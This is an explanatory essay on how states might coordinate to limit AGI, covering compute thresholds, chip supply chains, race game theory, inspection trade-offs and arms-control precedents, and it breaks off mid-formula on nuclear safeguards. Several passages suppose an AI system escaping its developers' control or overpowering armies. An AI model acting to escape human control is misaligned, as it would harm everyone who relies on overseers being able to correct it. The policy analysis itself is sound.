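# Coordinating states on the use of AGI: treaties on computing hardware and faster reaction to unexpected events

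## What is there to coordinate, and why do proposals start with computing hardware?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds humans at all intellectual tasks. Neither term has a sharp boundary. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an online essay against building such systems, says that no current definition will get everyone to agree on whether or when AGI exists. It attributes the most acute risks to systems that combine high capability, high autonomy and great generality. This excludes a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a capable, general system that can hardly act on its own. Governments that wanted to limit AGI jointly would need something that an inspector can recognise more easily than this combination, and most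 detailed proposals focus on computing hardware.

Proposals start with computing hardware because developers need it to make AI models. In training, a program runs a huge body of data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software. Both use compute, the computing power supplied by AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. Engineers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

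The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A chip that carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would take about 317 years to do that much arithmetic, while ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would take less than twelve days.

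### Limits in advance, and reaction to surprises

States can coordinate before anything has gone wrong by agreeing on what nobody may build, or what nobody may build without inspection. This requires a boundary that all parties interpret the same way, such as a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which the agreement bans, limits or monitors an activity. It also requires verification, a way to check that the parties comply. Negotiators can take their time over such an agreement, but they have to guess what the danger will look like, and some of their guesses will be wrong.

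A model may turn out to have an ability its developer never tested for, or a system may act in a way nobody planned. Reaction time, the time from the start of the event to an effective response, is then what counts. Somebody has to detect the event, work out who or what caused it, notify the governments concerned, decide what to do and do it, and a delay at any step holds up the rest. Reaction time mattered far more than treaty limits in the AI incidents of 2026.

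The two tasks overlap in one way, because a government that knows where the large collections of chips are can also have them switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that once all the chips are in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single place. Otherwise, success at one task does not substitute for the other. A state that has kept to every agreed limit may still be slow to notice trouble, and a fast emergency service does not stop a rival from building what a limit would have prohibited.

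### Why one state's rules may not be enough

A government acting alone can license the developers on its territory, make them report large training runs and hold them liable for damage. Its reach beyond its borders is limited, as Ansari observes of domestic regulators, but the harm can cross them. A finished model is a set of files, and nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them. Someone in a third country can run a copy and use it against people anywhere with an internet connection.

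Developers can also move. *Keep the Future Human* argues that outright prohibitions have to be international because a company can usually get round a local ban by relocating, whereas many rules for managing permitted systems can stay with individual countries. Developers can also move their work without relocating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the view of the board's independent scientists rather than the UN's, mentions developers who rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

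Only a few states matter most. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 164 frontier models released worldwide in 2025, of which Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68, or about nine in ten between them. This is only a rough guide, because it counts minor and major models equally, but it suggests that an agreement between the two governments would cover most frontier model development, and that if either refused, a large part would be left out.

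National rules on hardware already have effects far abroad. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* recounts how, from 2018, Washington pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The United States could do this because so few firms make the hardware AI developers need.

### Why hardware, and not data, algorithms or models

The standard statement of the argument comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They take the inputs to AI development, which are compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, together with the trained model that comes out at the end, and ask how easily a government could get a grip on each. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements:

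| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

This matters only because frontier developers have so far needed large amounts of compute. Basic measures of a model's performance improve along a power law as compute, data and model size grow, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the model's prediction error by a roughly constant proportion. Developers have responded by using more compute, and from 2010 the amount used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Inference also requires compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a model may run on a few dozen chips, but a company that serves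 the public needs thousands.

Hardware on this scale is hard to overlook. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips announced by Amazon's cloud division. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. Data centres can cover several football fields, and their owners have to apply for permits and a large supply of electricity. But an owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite pictures of a known data centre don't show what its chips are computing.

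Chips are also easy to count, and they have measurable specifications, such as operations per second and how fast chips pass data to each other, so two governments can write a limit as a number. Talent has no comparable unit. Sastry and colleagues consider measuring researchers by citation counts, but find that these counts vary by field and favour older people.

Economists call a good "excludable" if its holder can withhold it from others. A chip does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect an unwanted user. Data and algorithms stop being excludable once they are public, because every download is as good as the original. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem" and give the example of the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Model weights can be copied too. The developer can guard them, which is presumably why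 the table rates the trained model "medium" rather than "low", but a thief needs to succeed only once to get a full copy.

Governments care more about what a model can do than about how many chips it took to make, but abilities are hard to regulate directly because they are hard to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current methods for studying the inner workings of frontier models are inadequate for verifying those workings to another party. Tests of behaviour help, but somebody has to hand over the model first. Proposals therefore use compute as a stand-in. Even Keep the Future Human, which favours hard caps on compute, calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

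### Who can make the chips

Nvidia dominates design, the first step in producing an AI chip, but does not make the chips itself. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors above 90%. Akimitsu puts the leading supplier's share of the AI accelerator market at about 86% in 2025.

A factory needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They depend on mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, which, according to Jacobs, take months to make and align. However, some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips with other machines, though much less efficiently.

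Most of the factories that use ASML's machines to make AI chips belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Akimitsu repeats the common figure that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and the share may have changed since.

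A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory beside it. This memory consists of stacks of eight or twelve chips, and in the version known as HBM3E a stack can deliver about 1.2 terabytes a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, it is harder to make than ordinary memory, partly because manufacturers must connect the chips vertically through the stack, remove heat and get nearly every stack to work. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States hold the entire market. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC also does about 90% of this work.

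Akimitsu compares how concentrated these steps are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 (TSMC's 90%, squared) and EUV lithography 10,000. An authority would have to watch a dozen or more firms, with new ones appearing all the time, if it monitored AI through the firms that offer models, but only a handful if it monitored chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the parties to an agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards or, if necessary, halt production.

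China, like the United States and its allies, has leverage over chip production. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in tiny quantities in chips. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

China is also trying to develop the missing steps at home. It has a prototype EUV machine, which Jacobs, citing Reuters, dates to early 2025. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still produced no working chips by August 2026, and that China makes about five older-type lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. A Russian news report, *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026),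 describes an EUV light source that the Chinese firm Landau Flint showed at a trade fair in Shanghai. Staff there expected series production in three to five years. The firm lists one of its sources at just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds.

The gap looks narrower in memory. The United States bars the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory from selling it to China, and *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) found no Chinese manufacturer able to produce it in volume. But at the end of October, Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that the Chinese firm CXMT planned to start production anyway, with only 20% to 30% of its output usable. A company that accepts such losses is under pressure to learn quickly, and much of that pressure comes from the export controls.

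The case for starting with hardware rests partly on a market structure that may not last, and Ansari speaks of a narrowing window. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and developers have begun to train smaller models across continents over ordinary internet connections, without a single large, visible site. Finally, some specialised models could be dangerous even though they use too little compute for any sensible threshold to catch them.

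### Three families of proposals

Hardware treaties would require states to declare their AI chips, open large data centres to inspection, and cap or monitor what runs there. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals of this general type. A second group of proposals would let governments direct AGI development itself, through licences, emergency powers or public ownership. Rapid-response institutions are meant to help governments react faster, for instance through an incident channel, a standing line for telling each other about serious AI incidents.

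In practice, the families overlap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips checks for that notice before granting access. This system could support a treaty limit or a national licence, and would give an emergency team an early idea of where to look.

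## Why is it hard for rival states to agree?

Any international treaty, licensing system or emergency service needs rival governments to want it, but each might do best by carrying on while the other holds back. Whether this is true of AGI depends on how much the winner of a race would gain and how likely the race is to end in disaster. Most game theorists who study the race write about superintelligence, because the case that winning would be decisive is clearest there.

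### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma between two states that can each hold back or race, the best result for a state is to race alone. Mutual restraint comes next, then a mutual race, and the worst result is to hold back alone. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth more to each state than racing alone. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each state will do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or racing.

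| What a state gets | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is the source of the stag hunt payoffs of 5, 3 and 0. It ranks a mutual race between 3 and 0, and the value of 1 is only an illustration, as are all the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma row.

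People who favour racing usually assume that a state that loses cannot catch up afterwards. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes one of them as saying, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), this holds only if superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence and bring a leap in military power so sudden that rivals could neither keep pace nor interfere in time. Governments would also have to know that it would do both.

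Katzke and Futerman then argue that these same assumptions make racing a bad choice. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. If winning is this dangerous, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt. The argument is aimed at people who already believe that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to improve armies gradually, as electricity did, can reject both the urgency and much of the danger.

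A government may race to build superintelligence even though it takes the danger seriously. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally ruinous, so it builds. But the 20% is a guess about what China will do, and an agreement that brought it below 10% would reverse the decision.

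Even in a stag hunt, states may not hold back, because each has to be confident enough that the other will. With the numbers in the table, a state that expects its rival to hold back with probability p gets 5p on average from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so it holds back if p is at least one third. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. This overlooks how much the required confidence depends on the worst outcome. If holding back alone is worth −10, because the rival then dominates for good, the state needs to be about 85% confident, so the governments most afraid of a rival's decisive lead would be the hardest to reassure.

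### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates where one game turns into the other. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In one model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which lowers both states' payoffs by C. The 15% figure is a judgement that draws on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Racing while the other state pauses improves a state's odds of winning, and the improvement is larger when there is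 little uncertainty (σ) about what it takes to build superintelligence.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas in the paper give these thresholds:

| | Pausing pays if the rival also pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
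| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they put the ratio between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each would pause without any agreement. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier.

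Now suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with W and σ as in the first row. At C = 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the trailing state still races because cutting corners is its only chance of catching up. It joins the pause only when C reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the situation in which only the leader pauses "Subversion", and it would make the weaker state the obstacle to an agreement.

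Human extinction would be far worse than any of these thresholds requires, so the result depends mainly on what governments believe. The assumed 15% matters too. A government that puts the risk of racing at 2% joins a mutual pause only if C is above 3.5, even though cutting corners also gains it less speed. Roussel and colleagues think official concern is rising, citing President Biden's 2023 order that made developers share safety test results and the government AI safety institutes founded since. But Martin and Kelly point out in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order.

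The model is simple in ways that favour a pause. It assumes that there are only two players, that pausing removes the danger completely, and that one of the states still wins in the end. It also treats each state as a single actor, whereas a US president has to think about the next election. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which adds cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race, also concludes that danger could create the conditions for cooperation.

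### How quickly cheating has to come to light

In these models, each state chooses only once. In practice, states deal with each other for years and can punish cheating, which gives them a reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma.

As an illustration, take the prisoner's dilemma from the table and repeat it without end. Call the payoff from cheating T (5), from mutual restraint R (3) and from a mutual race P (1). A payoff one period later counts for only a fraction d of the same payoff now; d is called the discount factor. Suppose that cheating goes unpunished for k periods, after which cooperation ends for good. A state that complies gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat gets T for k periods and P from then on, which adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Compliance pays if

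dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 0.5. If d is 0.9, the other side must catch the cheat within 6 periods, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Complying yields a total of 30, while cheating yields 28.7 if it goes unpunished for six periods and 30.9 if it goes unpunished for seven. For a less patient state, with d at 0.8, the limit is 3 periods. A treaty can therefore survive slow inspections if governments care enough about the future, but not if leaders think only of the next year or two.

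The calculation assumes that the victim can still punish cheating once it is discovered. If the cheating state gains a decisive lead before anyone notices, the victim can no longer push that state's payoff back down to P. The cheating state then gets 5 in every period, for a total of 50 against 30 for compliance, so compliance isn't worthwhile however patient the state is.

Even a moderate chance of such a lead is enough to break the agreement. Suppose d is 0.9 and inspectors always catch a cheating state after three periods, well inside the limit of six. The state still gains by cheating if it has more than about a 31% chance of getting far enough ahead in those three periods. If the lead is worth 20 a period instead of 5, a chance of about 7% is enough.

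Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model can tell their government what happened but can no longer prevent it. He wants hardware that reports during training, a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties that rise in steps. He also concedes that a state that expects a large and lasting lead would have no reason to accept monitoring.

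All this applies to a state that wants to win alone. In a stag hunt, no state gains by cheating on a partner who complies, and inspections serve to calm each side's fear that the other will cheat. If a government is unsure whether its rival sees the situation as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, it will probably ask for the monitoring that a prisoner's dilemma needs.

### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

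Governments also learn from monitoring how far their rivals have got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds its AI first. An AI with safety level s works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners on safety.

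If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is seε/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

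If every team knows every other team's skill, the team in front needs to be only reckless enough that the second gains nothing by overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that means a 70% chance of disaster. In the remaining case each team knows only its own skill, and the weak teams take the risks. For two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

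| | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public knowledge can be better or worse than private knowledge, depending on the rivalry, and it can help when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the last row. More competitors usually make things worse. At full enmity and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the first column from zero to 60%.

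The result is a poor argument against inspections, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy makes this harder. In a later model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but more if they discover that they are close. An inspectorate would therefore do best to report whether each party keeps to the limits, and to reveal as little as possible about how close that party is to superintelligence.

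### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspections can also expose a state to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

They model a bargain between a state that could arm and a state that watches it. In each period the first state can spend an amount c on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. An agreement spares both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and this saving, S, is what the watching state can use to reward compliance. Secret cheating does not pay if

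δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

where δ is the discount factor and G is how much better off a newly armed state is than one that has been punished. The left side is the reward that the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A state that could arm quickly, or gain a lot by it, needs closer watching. Cyber weapons therefore need closer watching than warships of similar importance, because they look like civilian technology and are much harder to see.

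If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some level of monitoring would support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show this by considering perfect monitoring. The watching state would notice cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so neither side could lose by signing. By this reasoning, the prospect of a decisive advantage does not by itself rule out a treaty, provided that cheating is detected early enough. But the argument does not account for the possibility that a state might respond more slowly after closing its own AI projects under the treaty.

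Inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to reassure the watching state, but not so much that that state would rather use what it learned than keep the agreement. No deal is possible if reassuring one side takes more access than the other can safely grant. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use their findings to help overthrow the regime.

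The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see near the thing they want to check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do at almost any military base. They also argue that a country with a free press and privately owned sites has fewer secrets to lose than one whose army runs the sites and whose government controls the news. By this reasoning, inspections would probably expose more secrets in China than in the United States, though American companies have plenty of secrets as well.

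Daley applies the trade-off to AI. A large cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. To check that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and workload details. The monitor could then learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its computing power, which sites are used for military work and how a leading company trains its models.

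Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will spread through both. But they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that stand out from ordinary ones, and think states could keep these apart from the chips their armed forces use. Satellites could find such sites without inspections. They admit that this depends on training staying concentrated in a few places. It also depends on governments and companies accepting the separation, which companies may resist because shared clusters are convenient.

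*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring can make agreement harder if it also improves espionage. Daley describes a cycle that could result. A government that fears what rivals might infer from its data shares less of it. Its rivals are then less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the treaty use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the government's fear. AI can speed up this cycle because a rival could analyse old data years later with much better systems.

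He proposes monitoring that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what information leaves the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in a few small tasks. Nobody has yet shown that this works against a hostile state's intelligence services.

### What governments, companies and critics want

The Trump administration puts American leadership first. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for unchallenged American dominance in AI, and Martin and Kelly describe the plan as a call for an arms race. In September 2026, on the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he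 opposed "any form of globalist regulation", the American broadcaster VOA reported. He called superintelligence "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. His administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so he may not have meant systems that exceed humans at everything. In nearly every model described here, someone who sees a large prize and a small danger will race.

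US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees room for limited cooperation with China. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two countries would keep competing but had to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings, for instance by alerting each other to serious incidents. Rivals can agree to such measures and still compete.

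Beijing sounds more willing to set boundaries. At the White House summit, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control. China had also responded to the American plan of 2025 by calling for more international cooperation, which Martin and Kelly consider a reversal of the two countries' usual roles. But neither statement commits China to slowing down, and Beijing complains that American export controls hold its companies back. In late 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of China's Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A country that believes it is behind has a particular reason to distrust a pause, which may preserve the other side's lead.

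Some people who build AI now want more caution. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By September 2026 he was calling for restraint. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. VOA reported that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Both men have commercial interests in how governments regulate AI, but they are also warning about their own products.

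Others want to halt development. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed it. In a poll by the institute, 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence before it is shown to be safe and controllable. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

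Critics of a pause include James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who wrote that a ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The objection about China is the prisoner's dilemma again. It applies if one country stops alone, and a verified agreement that also bound China would largely answer it. The objection about innovation is harder to dismiss. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses loses ground to a rival that races, but the model leaves out delays to medical discoveries and economic growth. Including those delays would raise the thresholds for a pause by an unknown amount.

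Some experts also consider the danger overstated, as Martin and Kelly acknowledge. They reply with the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which states should act against a risk of enormous harm without waiting for scientific certainty. The principle supports taking some action, but it does not establish how much growth or security a government should give up to reduce a danger whose probability is disputed.

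### The United Nations and the AI summits

International meetings have produced declarations and research bodies, but no binding limit on AGI. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration of concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a smaller group of countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. Such institutes can develop common tests, which a later treaty would need, but they cannot stop a developer in another country.

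In 2024 a UN advisory body found a "governance deficit" in AI. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence. Neither can impose limits. The American AI plan of 2025 criticised bodies such as the UN for promoting "burdensome regulations".

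Some binding law on AI does exist. In 2024, the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI and human rights, and the EU passed its AI Act. Neither deals specifically with AGI. The rules have advanced furthest where they burden the leading AI powers least, which fits the general pattern that Martin and Kelly describe. AGI meets all three conditions under which, they say, states resist binding duties more: the duties restrict valuable interests, the risk is uncertain and compliance is hard to check.

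One proposal is to treat AGI separately from the other AI problems that the UN discusses, such as copyright and climate change. A narrow convention would regulate only the conditions under which developers build the most advanced models, and would require reporting and verification. States could begin with a general framework and add precise duties in a later protocol, as they did with climate change. Alternatively, the few countries that lead in AI could start among themselves. A small group would have fewer interests to reconcile, but it would have to include both the United States and China.

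## What does the record of arms control show?

The leading military powers have sometimes agreed to limit the weapons that mattered most to them. The history of these treaties shows which limits governments could check, which they evaded, and why several agreements ended.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets of battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their largest warships. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

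The negotiators defined a "standard displacement" so that every government would measure a ship's tonnage in the same way. It was the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments told each other what they were building, and foreign observers could count the ships, because nobody can hide a battleship in a shipyard for years. Weight was harder to check. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British dockyard found that it was well over its limit of 10,000 tons.

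The Washington Naval Treaty's caps on battleships held for more than a decade. But the treaty limited only the size of each cruiser, not their number, so navies built many of the largest permitted size until a 1930 treaty capped those too. Japan, unhappy with its lower share, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits on total tonnage ended two years later. A compute threshold invites the same evasion, because developers would have reason to build right up to the limit and improve whatever the threshold did not count.

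### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone would not stop states from making atomic bombs. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, called for a UN authority that would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and supply states with fuel for power stations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the authority would spread its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the arrangement collapsed and each country seized the plants on its soil, none would gain a large advantage over the others.

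Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's UN negotiator on atomic energy, presented a tougher version that June. He wanted to leave uranium mining to private companies, abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and subject violators to "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The United States would give up its bombs only at the end of a process that began with a survey of Soviet resources. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and the Security Council would oversee compliance with its veto intact.

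The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could learn where the Soviet mines and plants were and then refuse to give up its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm without any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building bombs in secret. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

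In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes might have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last, so they saw little reason to trade it away. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

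### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, set a more modest aim. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons, and in return the states that have them promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections under a system of checks called safeguards. In a state without nuclear weapons, safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use. In the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, they apply only at facilities that the IAEA selects from a list the government offers. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the agency's 2024 conclusion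 about those five covered only "selected facilities". The United States and China are both among the five, so an AGI treaty on the NPT model would limit inspections in the two countries whose restraint matters most to facilities their governments had offered.

Safeguards begin with declarations. A state sets up a national accounting system and gives the IAEA the design of each plant, including its layout and how material moves through it, before any nuclear material arrives. The agency divides the plant into areas and chooses points at which to measure what enters and leaves. The operator also files a list of its material, giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item.

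Inspectors then compare the books with what is there. At the end of an accounting period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

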